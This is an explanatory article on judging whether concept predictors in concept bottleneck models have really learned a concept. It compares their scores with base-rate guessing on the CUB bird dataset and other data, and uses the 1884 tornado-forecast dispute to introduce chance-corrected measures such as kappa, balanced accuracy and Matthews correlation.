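# Guessing from base rates: how to tell whether a model has learned a concept

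## Concept predictors, base rates and the black-eyed birds

A concept predictor is a machine-learning model, or part of one, that outputs whether a concept is present in an input. A concept here is a property that a human can name and label, such as "has black eyes" for a photograph of a bird. Researchers usually grade a concept predictor by its concept accuracy, the share of its predictions that match the labels, averaged over all concepts and examples. This measure is known to depend on each concept's base rate, the share of examples in the dataset that annotators labeled as having the concept. When the base rate is very high or very low, a predictor can score well by always giving the more common answer.

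*DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024), a paper on explaining the outputs of other models, tests its method on the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), a standard collection of bird photographs. An appendix lists how often each of seven concepts occurs, and "eye color: black" occurs in 83.75 percent of the photographs. A constant predictor, which outputs "black eyes" for every photograph, would therefore match the labels about 84 percent of the time. The frequency is 91.54 percent among warblers, the birds that the classifier in that experiment had to detect, and 82.62 percent among all other birds, so the constant answer does well in both groups.

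The 83.75 percent describes labels on photographs, not the share of birds in nature that have black eyes. The photographs came from a Flickr search, most species have about 60 of them regardless of how common the bird is, and crowdworkers recorded the attributes. Moreira and colleagues also simplified the labels by setting the concept to 1 for black, the most common eye color, and to 0 for everything else. A 0 may mean a red or yellow eye, or perhaps an eye too small in the picture to judge.

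### What concept predictors are for

The best-known use of a concept predictor is in the concept bottleneck model. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it as a model of the form f(g(x)). The function g predicts a list of named concepts from an input x, and f predicts the final label from those predictions alone. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, call g the concept predictor. For a bird, g might output wing color and beak shape, and f the species. Koh and colleagues also built a version for knee X-rays, in which g predicts ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and f predicts how severe the arthritis is.

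Another common concept predictor is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept from another model's internal activations. Often that other model was not trained on concepts. A person can inspect the probe's output but, as Koh and colleagues point out, has no clear way to change that one concept inside the model.

In a concept bottleneck model the person can do both. A radiologist who wonders why the model predicted severe arthritis can look at the concept values. If the model marked a bone spur where she sees an image artifact, she can overwrite that value, and f computes the grade again. Researchers call this an intervention, and it can make predictions much more accurate. On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical (root-mean-square) error of the predicted grade, which runs from 0 to 3, from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On CUB, Shin and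 colleagues halved the error in naming the species by correcting 12 concepts, starting with the least certain predictions, compared with 43 when they corrected concepts in random order.

All this assumes that the value for "bone spur" depends on bone spurs, which may not be true. Koh and colleagues trained one knee model with heavy weight on the final grade and little on the concepts. When they replaced its concept predictions with the true values, its error rose slightly. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which tests concept models on synthetic data, reports that corrections make most models more accurate but can make some less accurate when an automated procedure produces the set of concepts.

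Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, describe one way a correction could go wrong. Suppose the value for "curved beak" depends on the overall look of the species. During training, f then learns to treat that value as a sign of the species. If a user later sees that the beak is straight and changes the value, f responds as if the whole bird had looked different. They argue this from the mechanism and did not test interventions themselves, but the argument fits what happened with the knee model.

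Koh and colleagues proposed measuring concept accuracy on held-out examples to check that predicted concepts match the true ones. They note in a footnote that if the validation set is skewed, a model that relies on spurious correlations can still reach high concept accuracy. A lopsided base rate is an even simpler kind of skew, because a model can then reach high accuracy by always predicting the more common value, without using any correlation.

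### CUB and its two kinds of labels

Wah, Branson and colleagues assembled 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species for *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. Each photograph has labels for 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups. The belly color group, for instance, has 15 options. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, supplied the labels. Wah and colleagues warned that such attributes involve more error and more subjective judgment than species names do.

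The dataset's README, reproduced in GitHub's *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, describes two files of attribute labels. One contains a label for each photograph and how certain the worker was. The other contains the percentage of the time that a human thinks the attribute is present for each species. Some evaluations of concept predictors likewise use image-level labels, with a separate label for each photograph, while others use species-level labels, with one label shared by all photographs of a species.

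Koh and colleagues made species-level labels the norm. They considered the raw labels too noisy, since each came from a single crowdworker with no expertise in birds, and one worker might call a belly red where another would call it rufous. So they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", every crow got it. They then dropped the attributes that were present in fewer than 10 species after the vote, which left 112 of the 312. Most of these are usually absent (Koh and colleagues put the imbalance at about 1 to 9 on average), so black eyes, which are usually present, are a less typical case.

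The vote changes base rates. For a hypothetical species with 60 photographs, if 36 had the label "black eyes", the vote would apply it to all 60, and if only 24 had it, the vote would remove it from all of them. A base rate calculated from image-level labels therefore does not apply to an evaluation that uses species-level labels, even on the same photographs.

Using species-level labels also changes what counts as a correct prediction. Saralajew and colleagues compared these labels with workers' labels for individual photographs and found that they agree on about 82 percent of photograph-concept pairs. Keeping only the labels of which workers were fully certain removed nearly half of the pairs but raised agreement only to about 84 percent, so careless labeling does not seem to explain most of the mismatch. Some disagreements occur because a part is hidden, such as legs behind a branch. In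 nearly two thirds of disagreements, however, the worker marked the concept in the photograph and the species-level label is "absent". Many of these cases come from differences between the sexes and between plumages.

Shin and colleagues give the example of black terns, which have black underparts in most CUB photographs but white ones in a minority. After the vote, every black tern has the label "black underparts", so a predictor that correctly outputs "white" for a white-bellied tern is marked wrong, and one that outputs "black" is marked right. Koh and colleagues acknowledged such exceptions and judged the approximation mostly true for the dataset.

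Labels can be even further from what a person sees. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) scores concept predictions against annotations that its authors do not treat as ground truth. They say a high score shows that the concepts are consistent and learnable, but does not guarantee that the model learned them as intended.

### The two-by-two table

Concept accuracy counts two kinds of correct answer together, "present" when the concept is present and "absent" when it is absent. A two-by-two table of predictions against labels shows the two separately. The table below uses invented numbers for 100 photographs, 84 labelled "black eyes" and 16 without that label.

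| | Label: black eyes | Label: no black eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: black eyes | 72 | 4 |
| Prediction: no black eyes | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 84 | 16 |

This predictor is right on 72 + 12 = 84 photographs, so its accuracy is 84 percent, the same as the constant predictor's. Recall and the false-positive rate distinguish the two. Recall is the share of examples with the concept that the model marks as having it, here 72 out of 84, or about 86 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of examples without the concept that the model marks as having it, here 4 out of 16, or 25 percent. The constant predictor marks every photograph as having the concept, so its recall and false-positive rate are both 100 percent.

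The constant predictor would rank first on recall alone. The false-positive rate is needed to show that it does nothing useful, and that rate is computed from only 16 photographs. When a concept is common, the few examples without it provide most of the information about whether a predictor is useful.

The comparison works for other kinds of guessing too. A predictor that marks nine photographs in ten at random will mark about nine in ten in each column, so its recall and false-positive rate will both be about 90%. A clear gap between the two rates means that the predictions depend on something in the photographs that is correlated with the label, but the table cannot show what it is.

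### What "the model has learned the concept" can mean

Someone who reports that a model has learned to recognize black eyes may be making any of three claims, and they need different tests.

The weakest claim is that the model gives the usual answer, and plain concept accuracy is enough to support it. Moreira and colleagues counted a concept as predicted when its probability passed 0.5, then averaged the accuracies across concepts. A predictor that always gives the same answer for a concept can do well on such a measure, which is why *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026), a paper on recognizing pain in sheep's faces, calls pooled concept accuracy uninformative at best unless it is reported with the score from always giving the majority answer.

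A stronger claim is that the model can distinguish photographs with black eyes from photographs without them. Testing this requires scoring the two columns of the table separately and including enough examples of the rarer answer in the test set. This requirement differs from high accuracy, because a model can separate the two groups fairly well and still match fewer labels than the constant predictor. This happens because mistakes on the common answer add up quickly.

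The strongest claim is that the model recognizes a concept from the evidence a human would call that concept, which for eye color means the eye. Even a good two-by-two table doesn't establish this, because a predictor that recognizes the species and outputs its usual eye color can do well in both columns without using the eye. People make the same inference. A birder who sees a crow from behind will assume that its eyes are dark and will usually be right. This becomes a problem when a user takes the output as a report of what is visible in the photograph and corrects it on that basis.

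Testing this claim means changing the image or tracing where the score comes from, and Saralajew and colleagues did both. In their occlusion test, they blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to and measured how far the concept's score fell. They also blurred random patches, since any blur might disturb a model a little. One of the models was a concept embedding model, a variant of the concept bottleneck model that keeps a vector of numbers for each concept as well as a score. On species-level labels, its concept accuracy was about 95 percent. Its AUC, the chance that a random example with the concept gets a higher score than a random one without it, was about 0.90, where guessing gives 0.5. This is good evidence that its scores separate examples with the concept from those without it. But blurring the relevant part lowered the score, which runs from 0 to 1, by only 0.034 on average,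 just 0.017 more than blurring a random patch did.

The tracing test needs a model that computes each concept score from a small patch of the image. Saralajew and colleagues built one and found the patch with the highest score for each concept. They then checked whether that patch lay near the right part of the bird, using the positions of beaks, wings and tails marked by CUB's annotators. They ran this check only when the concept was present and the model had predicted it, so it shows where in the image the model's correct predictions come from but doesn't explain its false positives.

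## What guessing scores and how to compute it

Let p be the base rate of a concept, for example 0.84 for black eyes. The constant predictor's accuracy on the photographs is p if the concept is usually present and 1 − p if it is usually absent, which is max(p, 1 − p) in either case. This is the frequency baseline for accuracy, and you can find it just by counting the labels.

A guesser could also vary its answers to match the base rate, for example by answering "black" for a random 84 percent of the photographs. The guess and the label are then independent, so both are "present" with probability p² and both are "absent" with probability (1 − p)². The expected accuracy is the sum, p² + (1 − p)². At p = 0.84 this is 0.7056 + 0.0256, or about 0.73, which is 11 percentage points below the constant predictor.

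No other way of guessing does better than the constant answer. If a guesser answers "present" with probability q, whatever the photograph, its expected accuracy is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). For a fixed p this is a straight line in q, so accuracy is highest at one end, where the guesser always gives the same answer. This makes the constant predictor the stricter comparison. A predictor with 78 percent accuracy on black eyes does better than the frequency-matched guess but worse than the constant one, so a claim that a model is "better than chance" means little unless the reader knows which way of guessing it was compared with. Koh and colleagues use a "random predictor" as the reference point for concept error in one of their plots for CUB.

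Neither guess needs custom code. The Python machine learning library scikit-learn includes *sklearn.dummy.DummyClassifier*, which gives the constant answer when set to "most_frequent" and guesses according to the training frequencies when set to "stratified". In a small example in the documentation, three of the four labels are 1, and the constant answer scores 0.75. With several outputs, the classifier finds the most frequent answer for each one separately, as a list of concepts requires. The default setting was "stratified" in an older release, but in version 1.4 it is "prior", which gives the constant answer. On black eyes, the old default would score about 73 percent and the new one 84.

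For concepts with grades instead of yes-or-no labels, the best constant guess under root-mean-square error is the mean. Koh and colleagues rescaled each knee X-ray concept to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the training set, so always guessing 0 gives an error of about 1. The average error was about 0.53 for their bottleneck models and 0.68 for their best probe.

### Why a trained model falls back on the base rate

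A model can arrive at the constant answer through ordinary training. Most concept predictors output a probability q that the concept is present, and training adjusts the model to lower its cross-entropy loss. This loss is −log q for an example with the concept and −log(1 − q) for an example without it. Suppose the images contain no evidence that the model can use, perhaps because the eyes are only a few pixels wide. The best it can do is give the same q for every photograph, and its average loss is

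L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

The slope of this curve is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. The curve bends upward everywhere, so that point is the minimum. With p = 0.84 and natural logarithms, the loss is 0.44 at q = 0.84. It is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.75 at q = 0.99, where the 16 percent of photographs without black eyes have a very high loss. The model therefore learns to output 0.84. An evaluator who counts outputs above 0.5 as "present" will then label every photograph "black eyes".

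Weak evidence often leaves the answers unchanged too. A base rate of 0.84 means odds of 5.25 to 1 in favor of black eyes. If a model's probabilities are accurate, its answer changes only when evidence in the photograph favors "not black" by more than 5.25 to 1. A pale smudge that is twice as likely when the eye is not black would lower the output from 0.84 to about 0.72, and the answer would still be "black". A model that detects only evidence this weak has learned something about eyes, but it has the same accuracy as the constant predictor.

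Experiments have found networks close to the best constant answer in two situations, the first of which is early training. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, trained simple linear networks and image-recognition networks on labels arranged in a hierarchy. At first the outputs moved toward the average label and hardly differed between inputs. They came to depend on the input only later. Rubruck and colleagues proved that this must happen in linear networks with bias terms, which are learned constants that a layer adds whatever the input. Human volunteers who learned a version of the task over three days showed signs of the same pattern. Most of these experiments used squared error, for which the best constant is also the average label.

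The other situation is an unfamiliar input. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested trained networks on eight image and text datasets. The more the test inputs differed from the training data, the closer the predictions came to the best constant answer, which under cross-entropy is the set of label frequencies. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals inside the network, so that the bias terms determine most of the output. The pattern has exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered on purpose to fool the network.

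These experiments make it plausible that a concept predictor would guess on concepts it has barely begun to learn, or on photographs unlike those it trained on. They were not about concept bottleneck models, so they do not show how often a concept predictor guesses.

### What class weights change

Many researchers change the loss to counter this tendency. Koh and colleagues weighted the loss for each CUB concept by how unbalanced its labels were, to encourage the model to predict the rarer "present" labels instead of mostly "absent".

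Suppose the loss counts each example with the concept w times. The best constant output is then wp/(wp + 1 − p). If w is (1 − p)/p, examples with and without the concept contribute equally, and the best constant output is 0.5 for any base rate. For a base rate of 10 percent, w is 9. A model with no usable evidence then outputs about 0.5, which is the threshold, so small differences unrelated to the concept decide each answer. If those differences make half of the answers yes and half no, the model's expected accuracy is 50 percent.

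When the model does have evidence, these weights make it answer "present" whenever the evidence raises the probability of the concept above its base rate. Without weights, the probability would have to exceed 0.5. If a concept has a base rate of 10 percent but a probability of 15 percent in a certain group of photographs, the weighted model answers "present" for all of them and is wrong on 85 percent. It finds more of the rare examples but also makes more false alarms, so its accuracy can fall below the frequency baseline even though it uses the image. An accuracy below the baseline is therefore only weak evidence that a model trained with class weights learned nothing.

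*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) includes a concept classifier that leans heavily toward answering "present". The classifier, which used balanced class weights, had to recognize striped breasts in 59 test photographs of two kinds of sparrow. It found 97 percent of the 30 striped breasts, but only 54 percent of its "striped" answers were correct. These rates imply that it also marked about 25 of the 29 other birds as striped, which makes its accuracy about 56 percent (own calculation). Always answering "striped" would score 51 percent. The class weights may not explain this lean, because if the training photographs were as evenly split as the test photographs, balancing them would have changed almost nothing.

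### What averaging hides

The baseline for an average concept accuracy is computed by taking max(p, 1 − p) for each concept and then averaging the results. Averaging the base rates first gives the wrong answer. If half of the concepts have a base rate of 10 percent and half have 90 percent, the average base rate is 50 percent, which would give a baseline of 50 percent, but the constant predictor scores 90 percent on every concept.

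The baseline is high when most concepts are rare, and the usual rules for selecting concepts allow very rare ones. For CUB, Koh and colleagues required a concept to be present in at least 10 of the 200 species. Always answering "absent" for a concept at that minimum is right about 95 percent of the time. *CAT* (2024), a paper on hidden attacks against concept bottleneck models, uses image-level labels and keeps the 116 attributes that appear in at least 500 of the 11,788 photographs. An attribute at that minimum appears in about 4.2 percent of the photographs, so always answering "absent" scores 95.8 percent (own calculation). For the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues dropped 8 of 18 clinical signs because at least 95 percent of the training images lacked them, which they found left too few positive examples for a model to learn those signs accurately.

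Average accuracy over many rare concepts barely changes when a model learns one of them. Suppose a model never detects a concept with a base rate of 5 percent, and after more training detects it every time without a false alarm. Its accuracy on that concept rises from 95 to 100 percent, but this raises the average over 112 concepts by less than 0.05 of a percentage point, which most papers would lose in rounding.

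Splitting one attribute into several yes-or-no concepts can raise the baseline further. Suppose a bird can be one of ten colors, and an evaluator treats each color as a separate concept. If the bird is brown and the model predicts gray, it is wrong about both of those colors but correctly marks the other eight absent, so it gets 8 of 10 entries right. A model that marks every color absent gets 9 of 10. For the 15 belly colors in CUB, a model scores 87 percent by predicting a wrong color and 93 percent by predicting none. If every photograph had exactly one option marked in each of CUB's 28 groups, 28 of the 312 attributes would be present, and a model that marked every attribute absent would score 91 percent.

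An evaluator can avoid this by treating the color as one question with ten possible answers. A wrong color then scores zero, and the constant predictor scores only the share of birds with the most common color. Moreira and colleagues instead turned each of the 28 groups into one yes-or-no concept, the most common option against all the others. This removes the many easy "absent" answers. It also means that a model isn't penalized for confusing a white nape with a brown one, because both count as "not black".

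### The baseline for the 112 CUB concepts

Calculating the exact average baseline for the 112 concepts requires the label files, but published figures allow an estimate. Koh and colleagues report an average imbalance of about 1 to 9, which suggests that always answering "absent" would score about 90 percent. That is probably too high, because very rare concepts pull up an average of ratios. For example, two concepts with base rates of 5 and 50 percent have ratios of 1 to 19 and 1 to 1, which average to 1 to 10. That average suggests a score of about 91 percent, but always answering "absent" would score only 72.5 percent.

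The F1 scores in the same paper give a better estimate of the average base rate. F1 combines recall with the share of "present" answers that are correct. For answers pooled over all concepts, 1 − F1 equals the error rate divided by the sum of the share of entries labeled "present" and the share the model marks as present. Half of that sum should be close to the average base rate, unless the model gives far too many or too few "present" answers. The bottleneck models had error rates of 0.031 to 0.034 and an F1 of 0.92, which puts the base rate at 19 to 21 percent. The probe had an error rate of 0.093 and an F1 of 0.77, which puts it at 20 percent (own calculations). These estimates are rougher if Koh and colleagues calculated F1 for each concept before averaging. With an average base rate of about 20 percent, always answering "absent" scores about 80 percent on species-level labels.

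The label disagreements that Saralajew and colleagues counted affect about 18 percent of photograph-concept pairs, and in nearly two thirds of these only the image-level label is "present". The average base rate is therefore about 5 points higher for image-level labels, or about 25 percent, and always answering "absent" scores about 75 percent on them (own calculation).

| | Species-level labels | Image-level labels |
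|---|---|---|
| Average base rate (own estimate) | about 20% | about 25% |
| Always "absent" (own estimate) | about 80% | about 75% |
| Concept bottleneck model, Saralajew and colleagues | 94.8% | 80.2% |
| Concept embedding model, Saralajew and colleagues | 94.9% | 79.8% |

The true frequency baselines are somewhat higher than these estimates, because the constant predictor predicts "present" for the few concepts that are usually present. Accounting for the black-eyes concept alone would add about 0.6 of a point.

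On species-level labels, both models score far above the baseline, with roughly a quarter as many errors. Base rates can't explain such a score, though recognizing the species can, as a later section discusses. On image-level labels, the same kinds of model with the same 112 concepts score at most about 5 points above the baseline, and perhaps much less. Noisy labels explain part of the drop, since no model can predict a crowdworker's random mistakes. The models' AUC is still between 0.64 and 0.67, which shows that they have learned something.

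Two other experiments by Saralajew and colleagues are easier to interpret with a baseline of about 80 percent in mind. In one, they restricted a model to patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its concept accuracy on species-level labels was 76.2 percent, less than a predictor would get by answering "absent" every time, while its AUC was 0.74. In the other, they changed a standard concept bottleneck model so that its scores depended only on the direction of its internal vectors, not their length. Its species accuracy fell from 39.8 to 3.4 percent, but its concept accuracy fell only from 82.8 to 81.6 percent. They conclude that the lengths carried information about the species. The small change in concept accuracy may also mean that most of the original 82.8 percent was available from base rates alone.

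### Choices that move the baseline

A trained model learns frequencies from the training set, so the fairest baseline is a constant predictor that always gives the more common answer in the training labels and is scored on the test labels. Choosing the answer from the test labels instead gives max(p, 1 − p) for the test set, which is never lower. The two scores differ only when the more common answer changes between the sets. In the data of Moreira and colleagues, 48.68 percent of birds have a perching-like shape. If 51 percent of the training birds had that shape, the constant predictor would answer "present" and score 48.7 percent on test data with the published base rate, while "absent" would score 51.3 percent. For black eyes, no plausible split would change the answer. Readers of a published paper often have only one list of base rates, in which case max(p, 1 − p) is the stricter choice.

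Hidden parts are a bigger problem. CUB's annotators could mark an attribute as not observable, which is especially common for details of wings and tails. If an evaluator counts these labels as "absent", the base rate falls. Suppose 60 percent of the birds with visible legs have black legs, and the legs are hidden in 30 percent of the photographs. Counting hidden legs as "not black" lowers the base rate to 42 percent, so the best constant answer changes from "present", with 60 percent accuracy, to "absent", with 58 percent. For a rare concept, the same choice raises the baseline. If the base rate is 10 percent, for example, the baseline rises from 90 to 93 percent. The model can also gain accuracy by detecting that the legs are hidden, without identifying their color.

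The knee X-ray labels involve a similar assumption. Radiologists assessed most of the clinical signs only in participants who had clear arthritis in at least one knee at some point. Koh and colleagues set those signs to zero for everyone else, so some of the "absent" labels are for signs that nobody assessed. The simplest remedy is to compute both the model's score and the baseline twice, once with those labels and once without them.

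Weighting labels by certainty can cause a subtler mismatch between the base rates in training and testing. When Saralajew and colleagues trained on image-level labels, they gave a label a weight of 1 if the worker was certain and 0.1 if the worker had marked the attribute as not observable. A model that ignores the photographs would then learn the base rate among the labels with high weights, which may differ from the test set's base rate if the test set counts all labels equally.

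A model's accuracy should be compared with the baseline separately for each concept before averaging. The average gain is the same either way, but the individual gains show whether it comes from many concepts or from a few easy ones. It also helps to express each gain as a share of the constant predictor's errors. An improvement in accuracy from 95 to 97 percent removes 40 percent of those errors, while one from 50 to 52 percent removes only 4 percent.

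### Two published averages and their baselines

Moreira and colleagues report concept accuracies of about 75 percent on CUB. To compare that with guessing, we need to know which concepts the average covers. They kept the seven of their 28 concepts most closely related to the output of the warbler classifier they wanted to explain. Their accuracy measure averages over all the concepts in the model, so it covers these seven. The base rates below are theirs, and I calculated the other columns.

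| Concept | Base rate | Constant answer | Accuracy of constant answer | Accuracy of frequency-matched guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perching-like shape | 48.68% | absent | 51.3% | 50.0% |
| Bill shorter than head | 56.11% | present | 56.1% | 50.7% |
| All-purpose bill | 39.18% | absent | 60.8% | 52.3% |
| Black eyes | 83.75% | present | 83.8% | 72.8% |
| Black nape | 26.48% | absent | 73.5% | 61.1% |
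| Black as primary color | 35.54% | absent | 64.5% | 54.2% |
| Black back | 28.60% | absent | 71.4% | 59.2% |
| Average | 45.5% | | 65.9% | 57.2% |

On the test set, the four versions of their method score between 74.9 and 75.4 percent. The concept bottleneck models they trained for comparison score 75.5 and 75.8 percent, and a network trained only to predict the concepts scores 76.1 percent. All of these scores are 9 to 10 points above the constant predictor's, which means between a quarter and a third fewer errors. With 5,794 test photographs, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The published base rates may differ slightly from those in the test set, but not by enough to matter.

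The classifier's task was to detect warblers, but recognizing them and giving their usual concept values would improve only slightly on the constant predictor. A predictor that knew only whether each bird was a warbler, and gave the more common answer for that group, would average 67.7 percent (own calculation). The models must therefore have used other information from the photographs.

The average still does not show that any of them learned to recognize black eyes. The best one averages 76.1 percent. If it answered "black" for every photograph, it would score 83.75 percent on that concept and would need an average of 74.8 percent on the other six to reach the same overall result. The constant predictor averages 62.9 percent on those six, so the published average could reflect large gains on them and none on black eyes.

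Moreira and colleagues also tested their method on purchases from an online retailer, with six concepts that fraud analysts use, such as "suspicious delivery" and "high-speed ordering". All six concepts are uncommon, with base rates from 11.33 to 24.45 percent, so always answering "absent" scores 81.7 percent on average (own calculation). The models that explain a neural network reach concept accuracies between 82.3 and 82.6 percent on the test set, which is higher than on CUB but less than one percentage point above always answering "absent".

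The advantage over guessing is therefore less than one percentage point. The analysts had labeled only 506 test transactions for the six concepts, or 3,036 answers in total, and the models got roughly 17 to 27 more of these right than the constant predictor. The choice of test transactions could easily account for a difference that small. The base rates also come from a table that describes the analysts' labeled data in general, not specifically the test set. However, its percentages fit counts out of about 503 transactions, so the table may cover almost exactly the test set.

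Even so, these models do more than guess. The network that Moreira and colleagues trained only to predict the concepts was 82.3 percent accurate, hardly better than the constant answer, but its average AUC was about 0.78.

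## Scores that a guess cannot win

As the fraud concepts showed, accuracy and AUC can lead to different conclusions about the same outputs. A model that always gives the most common answer can have high accuracy, but its AUC is 0.5 whatever the base rate. Several other measures also give guessing a fixed score, but they weigh mistakes differently, so which of two predictors scores higher can depend on the measure.

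### Three predictors and 1,000 birds

In an example set of 1,000 bird photographs, 840 are labeled "black eyes" and 160 are not. Predictor A, the constant predictor, answers "black" every time. Predictor B is right on 800 of the 840 black-eyed birds and 80 of the 160 others. Predictor C is right on 706 of the 840 and 134 of the 160.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black eyes, answer "black" | 840 | 800 | 706 |
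| Black eyes, answer "not black" | 0 | 40 | 134 |
| Other eyes, answer "black" | 160 | 80 | 26 |
| Other eyes, answer "not black" | 0 | 80 | 134 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 88% | 84% |

A and C have the same accuracy because both make 160 mistakes. Accuracy above baseline is accuracy minus max(p, 1 − p), where p is the base rate. It is 0 for A and C and 4 percentage points for B, which makes 120 mistakes, 25 percent fewer than the constant predictor's 160. This is the right measure for someone who wants as many correct labels as possible and considers all mistakes equally bad. B is the best choice for that person, who has no reason to prefer C to a rule that ignores the photographs.

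C nevertheless gets about 84 percent right in both groups, which no rule that ignores the photographs could do. To give it credit for that, an evaluator needs a different score or a different guesser to compare it with. Many corrected scores have the form

(score − guesser's score) / (perfect score − guesser's score),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection.

### The tornado forecasts of 1884

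Most of these corrections come from a dispute over tornado forecasts in the 1880s, which drew in people from outside meteorology and which Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, reconstructs. John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, spent the spring of 1884 forecasting whether conditions in each of 18 districts favored tornadoes, usually for eight hours at a time. His results, pooled over three months, were these:

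| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley scored his tornado forecasts by the share that were correct, which was 96.6 percent. Two months after he published, the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that anyone could have forecast "no tornado" all 2,803 times, without looking at a weather map, and been right 98.2 percent of the time.

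Finley could even have raised his accuracy by discarding information. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, works out the results if Finley had flipped a coin for each tornado forecast and withdrawn about half of them. He would have correctly forecast 14 tornadoes instead of 28 and raised 37 false alarms instead of 72. His accuracy would have risen to 97.4 percent (own calculation).

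Gilbert proposed two replacements. The first drops the 2,680 easy successes and keeps the 123 occasions on which Finley had forecast a tornado, observers had reported one, or both. Finley was right on 28 of them, a ratio of 0.228. The second also allows for luck. If Finley's 100 tornado warnings had been spread at random over the 2,803 occasions, 51 of them with tornadoes, the expected number of hits would be 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8. Subtracting 1.8 from both 28 and 123 gives 26.2 / 121.2, or 0.216.

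Charles Sanders Peirce, the philosopher and logician, published another answer in *Science* that November. He imagined that a share i of the forecasts came from someone infallible and the rest from someone who guessed at random. If the guesser warns of a tornado with probability r, then

recall = i + (1 − i)r

false-positive rate = (1 − i)r.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves i, so Peirce's score is recall minus the false-positive rate. For Finley it is 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. His table looks like that of a forecaster who knew the answer 52 percent of the time and guessed the rest of the time, mostly "no tornado".

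For the birds, Peirce's score is 0 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.68 for C. B's results match those of someone who knows the answer for 45 percent of the birds and says "black" for 91 percent of the rest. C's results match those of someone who knows the answer for 68 percent and guesses more or less at random on the rest. Because of this random guessing, C's accuracy is no higher than A's. C would be more accurate if it said "black" for all of those remaining birds.

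Correcting a score for chance does not fix wrong labels. Finley thought his network of over 800 reporting stations was too thin to catch every tornado. Stephenson suspects this is why Finley forecast nearly twice as many tornadoes as observers reported. Some of the 72 false alarms may have been real tornadoes that nobody saw.

### Kappa, balanced accuracy and Matthews correlation

In 1888 the mathematician M. H. Doolittle extended Gilbert's allowance for luck to cover both answers at once. Murphy shows that Doolittle's formula is the one meteorologists now call the Heidke skill score, after Heidke's 1926 paper. When there are two possible answers, it is also algebraically the same as Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960 to measure how well two raters agree.

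Kappa compares a predictor with a guesser who gives the same mix of answers but hands them out at random. If the predictor answers "present" for a share s of the examples, that guesser's expected accuracy is

E = sp + (1 − s)(1 − p),

and kappa is (accuracy − E) / (1 − E). C answers "black" for 732 of the 1,000 birds, so E = 0.732 × 0.84 + 0.268 × 0.16 = 0.658. Its kappa is (0.84 − 0.658) / (1 − 0.658), or 0.53. B answers "black" 880 times, which makes E 0.758 and kappa 0.50. For A, E equals its own accuracy, so kappa is 0. Finley's kappa is 0.355.

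Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on examples with the concept and the accuracy on examples without it. For A it is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.50, for B (0.952 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.73, and for C (0.840 + 0.838) / 2 = 0.84. A guesser who says "black" with probability q, whatever the photograph, gets a share q of the black-eyed birds right and 1 − q of the others, so the average is 0.5 for any q and any base rate. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + recall − false-positive rate) / 2, which is Peirce's score on another scale. Several people reinvented Peirce's score, so medical researchers know it as Youden's index and some meteorologists as the true skill statistic. When a concept has more than two states, balanced accuracy is the average recall over the states, and the constant predictor scores 1 divided by the number of states.

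The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between predictions and labels when both are written as 0s and 1s. With TP and TN for correct "present" and "absent" answers, and FP and FN for wrong ones, it is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient ranges from −1 for total disagreement to 1 for perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than a random association. B scores 0.51 and C scores 0.56. For a constant predictor the denominator is zero, and researchers set the coefficient to 0 by convention. *CARE* (2026), a paper on AI agents that reason over conflicting evidence, uses the coefficient with balanced accuracy to catch models that collapse into giving one answer. Doolittle had reached the square of this coefficient by 1885. He also noticed the drawback of squaring, which removes the sign and so gives a perfect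 1 to forecasts that are always wrong.

| Measure | A | B | C | Best expected score for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Share of constant predictor's errors removed | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Recall minus false-positive rate | 0 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0 |
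| F1, "black" as the positive answer | 0.913 | 0.930 | 0.898 | 0.913 |
| F1, "not black" as the positive answer | 0 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

### The trap in F1

Many papers use F1 when labels are unbalanced. It is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of "present" answers that are correct, and it works out as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The F1 formula does not include correct "absent" answers. This helps when a concept is rare, because a model can't raise its score with thousands of easy absences. When the concept is common, the easy answers are the "present" ones, and F1 counts all of them. In the bird example, A scores 0.913 and C scores 0.898, so an evaluator using F1 would choose A, which never looks at the photograph.

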